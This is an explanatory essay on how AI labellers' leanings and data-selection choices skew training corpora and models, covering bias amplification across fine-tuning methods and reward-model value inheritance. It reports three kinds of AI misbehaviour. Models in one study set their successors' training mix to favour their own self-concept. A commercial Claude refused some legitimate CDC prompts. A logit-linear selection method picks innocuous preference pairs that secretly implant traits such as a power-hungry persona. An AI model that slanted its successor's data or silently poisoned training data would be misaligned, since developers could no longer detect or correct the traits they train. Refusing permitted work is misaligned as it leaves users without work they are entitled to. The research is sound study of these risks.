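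In the study, 354 Americans each rated the bias of six articles, drawn from a set of 300, on a six-point scale. Each person saw only one definition of each kind of bias. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models) rated all 300 articles under each of the 24 definitions.

Changing the concept moved people's average rating for linguistic bias by up to 0.84 points, and the models' by between 1.08 and 1.47. For contextual bias, the shift was 0.21 points for people and more than 0.7 for every model. The one exception was a small Llama model that gave almost every article the lowest rating for gender bias, whatever the definition. Explaining the same concept at greater length made little difference to people's ratings. The models' confidence again stayed nearly constant while their ratings moved. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people use a broad, everyday idea of bias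 to fill in whatever the definition leaves out, while models follow its wording more literally.

Both studies could be right. Casanova and colleagues also measured how often a model scored a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one. The average was almost the same without a definition (0.868) as with the correct one (0.864), even though the definition raised accuracy by about two points. So a definition seems to shift the model's cutoff between toxic and harmless without improving how it ranks texts. On the housing site, the client could probably make an AI labeller stricter or more lenient by rewording the brief. But if the labeller tends to rank posts that quote surveys above posts that tell neighbours' stories, rewording might not change that.

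Wessel and colleagues also found that people's own political orientation had almost no effect on their ratings, an estimated tenth of a point at most. This may still be compatible with the evidence that attitudes affect labels, because the articles came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. A reader who sees extra bias in the other side's articles and overlooks it in their own side's could end up with an ordinary average rating.

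Comparing AI labellers with each other is a poor substitute for comparing them with people. GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings of the same articles correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, while correlations between models and people ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some of that gap comes from noise in the human ratings, since people who used the same definition often disagreed. But all four models also rated bias lower than people did, and a client who only compared models with each other could easily miss a leaning they share.

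### Too gentle, too harsh, too neutral

Survey respondents often give the respectable answer instead of the true one, a tendency called *social-desirability bias*. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) looked for a similar bias in AI labels. The audit used three small open models and four prompts to label tweets on six tasks (hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony). One prompt was plain, one stressed safety and fairness, one described the model as a text-classifying function with no opinions, and one asked it to reason briefly before answering.

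The models made errors in different directions. With the plain prompt, the results on the three most sensitive tasks were as follows.

| | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets labelled harmless | 72.9% | 31.2% | 26.3% |
| Harmless tweets labelled offensive | 3.1% | 16.5% | 18.1% |
| Hateful tweets labelled harmless | 31.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Harmless tweets labelled hateful | 23.9% | 60.4% | 53.3% |
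| Tweets labelled as opposing abortion (reference labels: 67.5%) | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

Zephyr rarely labelled anything as offensive, while Mistral and Qwen labelled more than half of the harmless tweets as hate speech. Switching between these models halfway through a project could reverse a researcher's findings, even if nothing else changed.

On abortion, all three models undercounted opposition by 24 to 40 percentage points, labelling many opposing tweets as neutral. None of the prompts reliably helped. The prompt about safety and fairness made Mistral's estimate of opposition worse, lowering it from 43.9% to 37.1%. Asking for reasoning first raised Mistral's estimate to 53.9%, still well below the reference figure, but made Qwen's estimate worse.

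Totals can also hide errors. Zephyr estimated that 43.0% of the tweets in the hate-speech task were hateful, which exactly matches the reference figure. But it missed almost a third of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged nearly a quarter of the others, and the two kinds of error happened to cancel out.

Kotte does not claim to have found the cause, and social desirability is only one possible explanation. The three models differ in both their original training and their later tuning. A weak model might also choose "neutral" simply because it can't tell which side an indirect tweet supports. The abortion result is based on 280 tweets about one topic, and larger models may behave differently.

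Each of these patterns can affect one side more than the other, even though none is a preference for a side. If the housing scheme's opponents happen to write more angrily, a labeller that over-detects abuse will exclude more of their posts. Softening can misrepresent the balance of opinion even when it affects both sides equally. Suppose 60% of posts oppose the scheme, 20% support it and 20% take no clear position. If the labeller marks half of each side's posts as neutral, the opponents' measured lead shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20.

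### Political leanings and inherited values

Most leading models seem to have political leanings. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used several models, chosen partly for their mixture of leanings, to judge the neutrality of encyclopedia articles. According to the evidence it reviews, most models, including Claude, lean left of centre. Studies of Grok disagree, with some also placing it left of centre and others finding it the only right-leaning model they tested. Mistral is centrist by default but treats particular political entities unevenly. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), a study of seven models on political and economic topics, Mistral and Llama showed the least bias, and Phi and GLM the strongest leanings.

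It is less clear how far these leanings affect labels. A model's answers to political questions, or the articles it writes, don't show how it applies a client's definition to someone else's post. People with firm views can label fairly, and perhaps models can too. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* says only that such preferences might affect a model's judgements of bias. A known leaning gives a client good reason to test an AI labeller on the relevant subject, but is little help in predicting the size of the skew.

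The evidence about *reward models* is more direct. A reward model is a language model trained further on preference data to score any answer by how much people would probably like it. Developers use it in place of human labellers to score answers during reinforcement learning. Ideally its scores would depend only on the labellers' preferences.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the scores also depend on which language model the developer started from. They examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each model a question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had it score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer. In an earlier study, a Gemma-based model had given its top scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based model trained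 by the same developer on the same preference data had given its top scores to versions of "Freedom".

The researchers then used 54 versions of such questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They also used word lists that psychologists had sorted into *agency* (individual achievement, as in "success" and "skills") and *communion* (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). For the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized. Among the ten top-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

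The researchers traced the difference back through the earlier stages of training. For a question $x$ and a one-word answer $y$, they compared the probabilities that the two underlying language models give to that answer:

$$\log p_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)$$

In theory, this difference behaves like the score of a reward model that would turn Gemma into Llama. Very rare words can produce huge differences that never affect an answer, so the researchers weighted each difference by the average of the two probabilities. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" then ranked first among more than 85,000 entries, and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried. The models' raw probabilities showed the same split between agency and communion after pretraining,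 before any instruction tuning.

Training on more human preference data reduced this difference but did not always remove it. The researchers trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed, but in a run with about 77,000 preference pairs it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In their experiments, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two close together. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs, and two reward models that another team had trained with a different method still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000.

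A client could therefore pay for many careful human judgements and still get a scorer whose values come partly from a model that someone else pretrained. How much this matters for a real task is uncertain, because the experiments used mostly one-word answers to very broad questions. A preference for "freedom" over "love" does not show how a scorer would rate posts about a housing scheme. A Llama-based scorer might favour posts about an owner's right to build and a Gemma-based one might favour posts about neighbours, but Christian and colleagues did not test anything like this.

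An AI labeller might also favour data that reproduces its own traits. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on different accounts of what a model's "I" refers to. They then asked the models to set the mix of training examples for a successor, and the models increased the share teaching their own account in 67% to 88% of responses. These were hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained each version only once.

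### From a sample of scores to a whole corpus

Even a small language model is too slow to score trillions of words, so developers have it score a sample and then train a faster filter to predict those scores. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes each step.

The team asked a language model to rate 500,000 web documents as low, medium or high quality according to written criteria. The model also gave a short justification for each rating and recorded the document's topic and type. The team then fine-tuned a much smaller model to predict the rating from the text. This classifier scored 75% on a standard measure that combines how many documents of each grade it finds with how often it is right. The team ran it over their web text at 20,000 documents per second, or about 14 hours per billion documents, and used the results to decide which documents to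 keep and how much weight to give each in training.

If the large model departs from the brief, the small model learns to reproduce those departures. The small model also adds errors of its own. It read at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each document, and it is less able to follow an argument, so it may rely on surface features that happened to accompany high ratings in the sample. For example, if the large model gave slightly higher ratings to posts in favour of building, the small model could learn to give higher scores to posts that use supporters' vocabulary.

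Cutting off everything below a threshold can turn a small leaning into a large skew. Suppose an AI labeller scores posts in favour of building 0.2 points higher than equally good posts against, and the scores on each side follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the filter copies the scores exactly and each side wrote the same number of posts. If the filter accepts everything above the opponents' average score, 58% of the supporters' posts and 50% of the opponents' pass, so supporters make up 54% of the chosen data. If the client wants only the best posts and sets the threshold two points above that average, 3.6% of the supporters' posts and 2.3% of the opponents' pass, and the same leaning gives supporters 61% of the chosen data.

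Some filters learn from a reference set instead of from AI scores. The developer picks a small collection of good text, and the classifier learns to tell it apart from the general pool. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what such a filter selects. If the classifier is as good as possible and has seen equal numbers of both kinds of text, document $x$ gets the score

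$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{pool}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is how likely such a document is in the reference set, and $p_{\text{pool}}(x)$ is how likely it is in the pool. A kind of text three times as common in the reference set as in the pool scores 0.75. Text that is about as common in the pool as in the reference set scores only about 0.5, even if it is typical of what the developer picked. The filter therefore favours whatever distinguishes the reference set from the pool, which may not be what the developer valued in it.

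These filters improve models. In most of the researchers' experiments, models trained on more strictly filtered text did better on a science test. In one comparison, a model trained on filtered text scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the larger dataset used as the filter's reference. But a filter that raises test scores can also select for qualities nobody intended.

### Style and social background

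Filters can differ in the length of the documents they choose. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) compared the text that different filters chose from the same web corpus, where documents averaged about 3,500 characters. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, learned from AI scores and chose documents averaging 5,100 characters. The filter behind DCLM, another popular collection, learned from a reference set and chose documents averaging 2,500 characters.

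Longer pages may be more educational, so a difference in average length doesn't prove that a filter has gone wrong. Nait Saada and colleagues found clearer evidence of a filter going wrong. One of their reference sets contained shorter texts than the pool, and the classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. Adjusting the lengths in the reference set did not remove this preference. It disappeared only when they also trained the classifier on shorter examples from the pool. A filter trained on a different reference set never developed the preference.

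Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested style more directly by trying to hold the content fixed. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions with three filters, all trained on AI scores for educational value from 0 to 5. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Depending on the filter, about 5% to 7% of the documents passed the usual threshold of 3 only after being rewritten. The increase appeared in all 26 subject areas they checked with the FineWeb-Edu filter, which also favoured some subjects over others, with science near the top.

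Tidying up a page can make it easier to learn from, so some of the increase may be deserved, and the researchers acknowledge that the rewriting was imperfect. Three master's students also rated each of 100 documents using the AI labeller's instructions, and their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the labeller's. At least part of the filters' overly high scores therefore came from the labeller. However, the researchers had picked the documents whose filter scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary web pages could be smaller.

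Length bias and a preference for Wikipedia-like prose are biases of style, but they can still affect which viewpoints a filter keeps if the two sides of a dispute write differently. A planner's summary of a housing scheme probably looks more like an encyclopedia entry than a resident's account of the noise does, so a filter with these biases would keep more of the planners' writing.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, reports that quality filters often systematically exclude particular communities and topics. Filters trained on Wikipedia and a collection of popular web pages tended to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Classifiers that remove toxic text often show racial and linguistic bias. Each of these filters reflects a judgement about whose writing is good or acceptable, even if the developers thought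 of it as a technical choice.

The filters that favoured wealthy areas learned from reference sets, not from an AI labeller's scores, so they aren't evidence that an AI labeller's political values pass through a filter into a corpus. The direct test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train two filters on scores from AI labellers with opposite leanings, using the same sample and the same definition, and compare the viewpoints each filter accepts. There is evidence that models have leanings, that scorers can inherit values, and that filters copy their labellers' habits, but how much an AI labeller's values affect the final corpus is unknown.

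### When a person checks the AI's label

Clients often have a person check an AI labeller's work. This check is less likely to catch bias if the person sees the AI's answer while deciding.

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to classify American news articles as left, centre or right and to say how confident they were. Participants then saw GPT-4's label with either a brief or a detailed explanation, and answered again. Their confidence rose whether or not GPT-4's label was reliable. Those who saw detailed explanations had about three times the odds of changing their answer as those who saw brief ones. For example, if 10% of people switched after a brief explanation, about 25% would switch after a detailed one.

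Some of the rise in confidence might come from thinking about the article a second time. It is also hard to say when people were wrong to follow the AI, because the researchers judged reliability against the known leaning of each article's publisher, and a left-wing newspaper can publish a neutral article. A good explanation may sometimes have pointed out something the reader had missed. But confidence that rises regardless of reliability doesn't help anyone tell good labels from bad ones. A client might request a fuller explanation as a safeguard, but it seems to make the AI's answer more persuasive.

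The effect matters most when many people check the same labels. Suppose each checker scores a post, sees the AI's score, and moves a share $w$ of the way towards it. If the checkers' own scores average out to the correct one and the AI's score is off by $b$, the average after checking is off by

$$w \times b$$

Like any shared leaning, this error doesn't shrink when the client adds more checkers. If the AI scores posts in favour of building 0.6 points too high, and checkers move a third of the way from their own scores towards the AI's, 0.2 points of the error remain. The checkers will also agree with each other more than they would without the AI, so a client who treats agreement as a sign of quality may prefer these labels to independent ones.

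## How a skew in the chosen data changes the trained model

Suppose the housing labeller chooses 15% of the posts in favour of building and 10% of the posts against. If there were equal numbers of each to choose from, this gap of five percentage points gives the chosen data 50% more posts in favour than against. The effect on the model depends on how the engineers train it, and some training methods make the skew stronger than it was in the data.

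### From selection rates to shares

Let $\pi$ be one side's share of the pool, $a$ the selection rate for that side's posts, and $b$ the rate for the other side's. From a pool of $N$ posts, the labeller chooses $\pi a N$ from the first side and $(1-\pi) b N$ from the other. The size of the pool cancels out, so the first side's share of the chosen data is

$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\, b}$$

The housing pool has 50,000 posts on each side, so choosing 15% of the posts in favour and 10% of those against gives 7,500 and 5,000, a 60:40 split. That is a skew of 10 percentage points if the brief calls for equal numbers, but it could be correct if the brief calls for judging every post by the same standard.

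The same result is simpler when written as odds. The odds in the chosen data equal the odds in the pool multiplied by $a/b$, so only the ratio of the two rates matters. Rates of 1.5% and 1% would also turn an even pool into a 60:40 split. The ratios from successive steps multiply. If the supplier's search, the labeller's choices and a filter each favour supporters by a ratio of 1.5, an even pool ends up with odds of about 3.4 to 1, and supporters have 77% of the data. Someone who checked only one of these steps would find a ratio of just 1.5.

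Counting posts can understate the imbalance. When engineers train a model to reproduce text, each token usually carries equal weight, so longer posts influence the model more. If supporters' posts averaged 300 words and opponents' 200, a 60:40 split in posts would be a 69:31 split in words.

The housing model sorts posts rather than writing them, but the skew can affect it too. Suppose the 12,500 constructive examples go into training with 12,500 unconstructive ones that are split evenly between the sides. About 55% of the posts in favour then carry the "constructive" label, compared with 44% of the posts against. Even if every label is correct, the model can improve its predictions by taking a post's side into account, especially when the post's quality is hard to judge. Reweighting the chosen posts can restore the proportions, but it can't bring back the good posts the labeller passed over.

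### Eleven mixtures of opinion

The formula gives the share in the data, but only an experiment can show how that share affects the trained model. Liu and colleagues ran the most systematic one. They used OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which records how different groups answered. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no more than a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

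For each comparison, they kept the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They trained on half of the questions, each in 25 wordings, and tested on the other half. They made eleven versions of each training set, with the same questions but with the share of answers from the first group rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

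The researchers trained three *base models*, which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. They used five training paths, all starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One used only SFT, and the others added direct preference optimisation (DPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so any lean came mainly from the final stage.

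Each method used the mixture differently. In SFT, it determined how often the model imitated each group's answer. In DPO, it determined how often each group's answer was the preferred one in a pair. In GRPO, the scorer picked one group's answer at random, using the mixture's probabilities, and rewarded the model for matching it.

To measure the result, the researchers counted the questions on which the model gave the first group's usual answer ($n_1$) and the second group's ($n_2$). The *agreement score* for a model trained with a share $p$ of the first group's opinions is

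$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with the two groups equally often. The *amplification score* measures how much further the model leans than its data:

$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

If the model leans exactly as far as the data, the amplification is zero. A positive score means that the model exaggerates the imbalance.

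A 60:40 mixture, like the one in the housing example, had a large effect. After SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 0.72. It was 0.75 and 0.77 on the paths that ended with DPO, and 0.70 after SFT followed by GRPO. The exception was the path through DPO and then GRPO, where even 80% Democratic answers raised agreement only to 0.74.

The averages below cover the three models and the three comparisons, using the eight unbalanced mixtures between 10% and 90%.

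| Training path | Amplification on questions the training covered (points) | Amplification on other questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On the covered questions, average amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and path. The exception was Qwen on education after GRPO and then DPO. The path affected amplification more than the model or the pair of groups did.

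Part of the amplification comes from counting only each model's top answer. A model that learns a 60:40 mixture perfectly gives one answer a 60% probability, but if it always picks the likelier answer, it will pick that one every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on all five paths, most of all after SFT, but it did not disappear overall. In many real systems, though, the top answer is what matters. A site that promotes every post above a cutoff also turns small differences in score into a yes or a no.

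The researchers suggest that GRPO amplifies a skew less than DPO because GRPO depends on variety among the model's own answers. When all eight of its answers to a question are the same, the model learns very little. DPO doesn't need that variety. It also left models very confident, even after balanced training, so a GRPO stage that followed it had little variety to learn from. This fits the results, but the researchers present it only as a possible explanation.

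Amplification also persisted when the experiments used a different random seed or test-prompt wording, mixed in general training data, updated all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, or started from instruction-tuned models. Scores on three standard tests of social bias did not consistently follow the models' opinions, so a client who relied on such a test could miss a political lean.

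The exact figures probably won't carry over to other tasks. They come from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on a few thousand multiple-choice answers about divisive subjects. On many of the questions, the two groups' overall spread of answers was quite similar and only the most common answer differed. The housing labels record whether a post is constructive, which teaches a model opinions less directly than survey answers do.

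### New questions, and reasoning before answering

The models also leaned to one side on questions left out of the training, though less strongly. Agreement moved towards the majority opinion as that opinion's share rose, mostly between 30% and 70%, and then levelled off. Average amplification was negative in 43 of the 45 combinations.

A model with negative amplification can still be skewed. A model that copied all eleven mixtures exactly would average 27 points away from equal agreement. On the party questions, the models averaged about 35 points where the question was covered and 19 to 26 where it wasn't. A skew in posts about one housing scheme might therefore affect how a model treats a dispute over a new road, even if the training data never mentioned roads.

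In a separate set of runs, training the models to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer weakened the effect. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote the example reasoning, arguing for whichever answer the mixture called for. Agreement on the covered questions then followed the mixture closely. A 60:40 mixture still produced a lean of roughly 60:40, so reasoning removed the exaggeration but left most of the imbalance in the data.

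This result comes from models trained on reasoning for both sides. Asking an existing model to think first may have less effect, as Kotte's mixed results with AI labellers suggest.

### Training a preference away

A client who discovers a lean may try to correct it with more training on balanced data. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving eleven copies of Llama different political leans through SFT. The copies' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The researchers then trained each copy further on each of the eleven mixtures, looking for one that brought agreement back to 0.5. They repeated the experiment with Qwen and OLMo, giving 33 starting points in all.

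A second round of SFT brought the model to equal agreement every time, whatever its original lean, using a final mixture between 40% and 60%.

DPO was less effective. A balanced mixture barely changed the models' leans, and correcting extreme leans took a clear majority of opposing opinions. A housing client in this position would have to commission data that favoured the opponents, and would need to know the direction and size of the original lean, because too large a correction could produce a lean the other way.

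From some starting points, no mixture restored the balance. With a single stage of DPO or GRPO after SFT, at most two of the eleven starting points for each model failed to reach 0.5. With GRPO followed by DPO, 10 of the 33 starting points across all models failed. DPO followed by GRPO amplified least but was the hardest to correct, with 17 of the 33 failing. If a model gives its preferred answer every time, GRPO has no opposing answer to reward.

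The comparison put the longer paths at a disadvantage, however. The researchers used the skewed starting mixture for every stage before the last, so a three-stage model had gone through two rounds of skewed training before the correction began, and a two-stage model only one. Some of the difference could come from that extra round rather than the methods.

Even a successful correction may not last. The researchers fine-tuned their models on 40 more examples that gave the answers of whichever group the model currently favoured less. In Qwen models that had kept their original lean through later training, 20% of the answers matching the favoured group changed to match the other group, compared with 55% in models whose lean had been changed by that training. For OLMo, the figures were 26% and 64%. Two models with the same agreement score can therefore respond very differently to further training.

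### Passing a preference to another model

To test whether distillation would pass these preferences on, Liu and colleagues took pairs of Llama models that leaned in opposite directions and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test collections: sentence puzzles, general-knowledge questions and school mathematics problems. They then trained three small models on those answers, without any opinion questions.

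The *preference gap* is the agreement score of the student whose teacher favoured the first group, minus the score of the student whose teacher favoured the second. If the answers contained no information about the teacher's opinions, the gap should be around zero. It was positive for every training path, test collection, comparison and student model tested, including on opinion questions left out of the teacher's own training. The gap was widest for teachers trained with SFT and then GRPO, and narrowest for teachers trained with SFT and then DPO.

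The teachers had trained only on opinions and were not good at these tasks. The students scored about 50% on the sentence puzzles, no better than guessing. A capable teacher's answers might carry less of its preferences, because correct answers to a mathematics problem can vary less. Still, a supplier who uses a language model to label harmless material can't assume that the labels are free of the model's opinions.

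### Traits that no example mentions

Researchers call this kind of transfer *subliminal learning*. In the best-known experiment, they tell a teacher model to love owls and then have it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, though its training data contains no mention of owls.

Choosing examples can have a similar effect, without anyone writing new ones. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrated this with a method they call *logit-linear selection*. They started with preference data, writing $p$ for the prompt, $r^+$ for the preferred answer and $r^-$ for the rejected one. They described a trait in an instruction $s$, such as "you love owls", and gave each pair the score

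$$w = \log\frac{P(r^+ \mid p, s)}{P(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{P(r^+ \mid p)}{P(r^- \mid p)}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a language model gives to an answer, with or without the instruction. The score measures how much the instruction strengthens the model's preference for $r^+$. If the preferred answer is normally twice as likely as the other, and 2.2 times as likely with the instruction, the score is about 0.1. The prompt could be about budgeting, and neither answer has to mention an owl.

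The theory behind the method represents an instruction as one long list of numbers, $\phi(s)$, and a prompt with its answer as another, $\psi(p, r)$. Multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results gives approximately the log-probability of the answer:

$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(p, r)$$

Syla and Li (2026) report in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on a talk about the work, that earlier experiments support this approximation with lists of about 10,000 entries. An instruction then corresponds to a direction, the difference between its list, $\phi(s)$, and the list for no instruction. Each preference pair pushes the model slightly along that direction or against it, and the score $w$ estimates this push.

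Most pushes are tiny, and in a random sample they largely cancel out. Suppose they average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The total from 10,000 random pairs will typically be about 100 in either direction. If someone instead chooses 10,000 pairs whose pushes average 0.1, the total will be around 1,000. Someone reading one of these pairs would see nothing unusual, because 0.1 is small compared with the normal variation. The same arithmetic applies to labellers who share a leaning.

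*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes tests of the method on a standard collection of preference data for training helpful assistants. The tests covered three kinds of trait: fondness for an animal, answering in a particular language, and the persona of a power-hungry ruler. For the animal tests, the researchers removed every example that mentioned that animal. For the language tests, they kept only English examples. The trained models still showed the traits without being instructed to. When asked to explain budgeting, one model used "the elephant in the bushes" to mean large unexpected bills.

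DPO training could also produce a trait regardless of which pairs it uses. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested this by training other models on a random subset of the pairs. The selected pairs raised the trait more than the random ones did, so the choice of pairs was responsible.

The effect depends on how engineers train the model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection experiment with a fondness for owls and four public preference datasets. The same selected data could produce a clear preference under some training settings and almost none under others. In their number-sequence experiments, a model trained on about 26,000 sequences from a cat-loving teacher named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training updated all its weights, and 87% when it updated only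 a very small add-on. Many companies use add-ons because they are cheaper, and might expect this smaller change to be safer. Larger sets of distinct examples also strengthened the effect.

Findings differ on whether hidden traits can pass between unrelated models. Anthropic reported that traits in the original number-sequence experiments did not pass reliably between different base models. The apparent exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably had a common starting point. Feng and colleagues also found only weak transfer of number-sequence traits between base models. But Aden-Ali and colleagues found that data subsets chosen with one model affected models from other families, and in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, preferences passed from Llama to Qwen and OLMo.

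These results may differ because the kinds of data differ. Number sequences seem to carry patterns specific to one model, while ordinary answers can also carry faint traces of meaning. In a related experiment, a teacher with a hidden preference answered everyday questions, and the researchers filtered out any answer that seemed to reveal it. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models could often still find subtle signs of the preference in the remaining answers. The pairs chosen by logit-linear selection might contain similar traces. For example, removing every mention of owls would still leave answers about forests or the night, which a different model could learn from.

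In all the selection experiments, the researchers deliberately chose examples to promote the trait, using a score designed to find them. The experiments show that the choice of examples alone can pass on a trait, but not how often this happens by accident. A person who labels posts can't see the probabilities behind that score and weighs many considerations at once, so their choices would probably push the model towards any particular trait much less on average.

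It is easier to imagine an AI labeller skewing the data by accident. The score compares a model's preferences with and without a trait, and an AI labeller that already has the trait would choose between answers using something like the preferences of the model with the trait. Its choices could then favour pairs that pass the trait on, but these experiments did not test that. The closest evidence comes from ordinary preference data. *Where do LLM values come from* describes work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which identified the features that a DPO dataset favoured and found that they correlated with how a model's behaviour changed after training on it. This supports the idea that unplanned patterns in preference data affect models, but it does not show that a labeller's values caused the patterns.

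### Political content in real training data

Controlled experiments can't show how one-sided real training data are. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined about 1.4 million documents from six datasets used to train the open models OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. Two language models classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral, but every dataset had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, with ratios ranging from 1.66:1 to 6.28:1.

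AI labellers did the sorting, so their own leanings could have affected it. On news articles that people had already labelled, the two models recognised 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so they may have undercounted left-leaning text. A separate count of articles from left- and right-leaning news outlets showed an imbalance in the same direction in the three pretraining datasets where the researchers could check.

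They then compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare, and law and order. For each issue, they counted the documents that supported a policy ($S$) and those that opposed it ($O$), and gave the dataset the stance score

$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

The score runs from −1, if every document with a view opposes the policy, to 1, if they all support it. The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They asked each model about every statement 2,160 times, with different wordings and repeated samples.

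Across seven pairings of a model with its data, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, so a model tended to support the policies that its training documents supported. The correlations ranged from 0.66 for Pythia to 0.96 for OLMo 3 after SFT.

Eight issues are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and Pythia's includes zero, partly because many of Pythia's answers were unusable. The issues are also related. A text that supports more welfare spending is likely to support environmental protection too, so almost any left-leaning dataset would resemble almost any left-leaning model, and the eight issues provide less evidence than eight unrelated ones would.

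The stances of the four pretraining datasets also correlated with one another, at 0.96 on average, although the datasets came from different developers and the three model families had no training data in common. Suppose a model's stances correlate at 0.92 with those of its training dataset, which in turn correlate at 0.96 with those of a second dataset. The model's stances must then correlate at 0.77 or more with the second dataset's, even if the model was never trained on it. A high correlation therefore can't show that a particular dataset produced a model's opinions.

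Ceron and colleagues do not claim that the data caused the models' stances, and they say that changing the data might not change those stances in proportion. Liu and colleagues do provide causal evidence, because they changed only the mixture of answers and the models' opinions changed with it. But they used small, concentrated sets of opinions, whereas only about 5% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the later training examples that Ceron and colleagues studied leaned either way.

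The imbalance in these datasets may also not be a skew in the sense used here, since it is unclear what proportions their developers wanted. It could come from the web itself, the collection method or filtering. There is little sign that filtering made it worse, as OLMo 3's more selective pretraining dataset had a slightly lower ratio (1.66 to 1) than its broader one (1.77 to 1).

The most one-sided data came from the later stages of training, with ratios of 6.28 to 1 in OLMo 3's SFT data and 4.46 to 1 in its DPO data. Developers choose this material much more deliberately than web pages, so their judgement and that of their labellers influence it more. But the base model already leaned in the same direction before it was trained on any of it.

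## Why clients object, and when a labeller's judgement is defended

A client who learns that a labeller's values have biased a model can object on several grounds, some much stronger than others. A few of these objections depend on what the brief said. Others apply equally to the client's own influence over the data, and many defences of labellers' judgement start from this point.

### What the client ordered and what it answers for

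Clients' plainest complaint is that the system doesn't do its job. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic had set the model's limits for its customers in general, and a disease agency isn't a typical customer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record shows that the CDC suspected malice or even carelessness.

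Whether this complaint is justified depends on the brief. The housing brief requires equal treatment, so a labeller who accepts doubtful posts more readily from one side has broken it, even if they didn't mean to. But the brief has no rule about sarcasm, so a labeller who counts sarcasm from either side as disrespect hasn't ignored the client's instructions. If the client dislikes the result, it can rewrite the brief.

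Clients also have to answer for what their systems do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its website chatbot wrongly said that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

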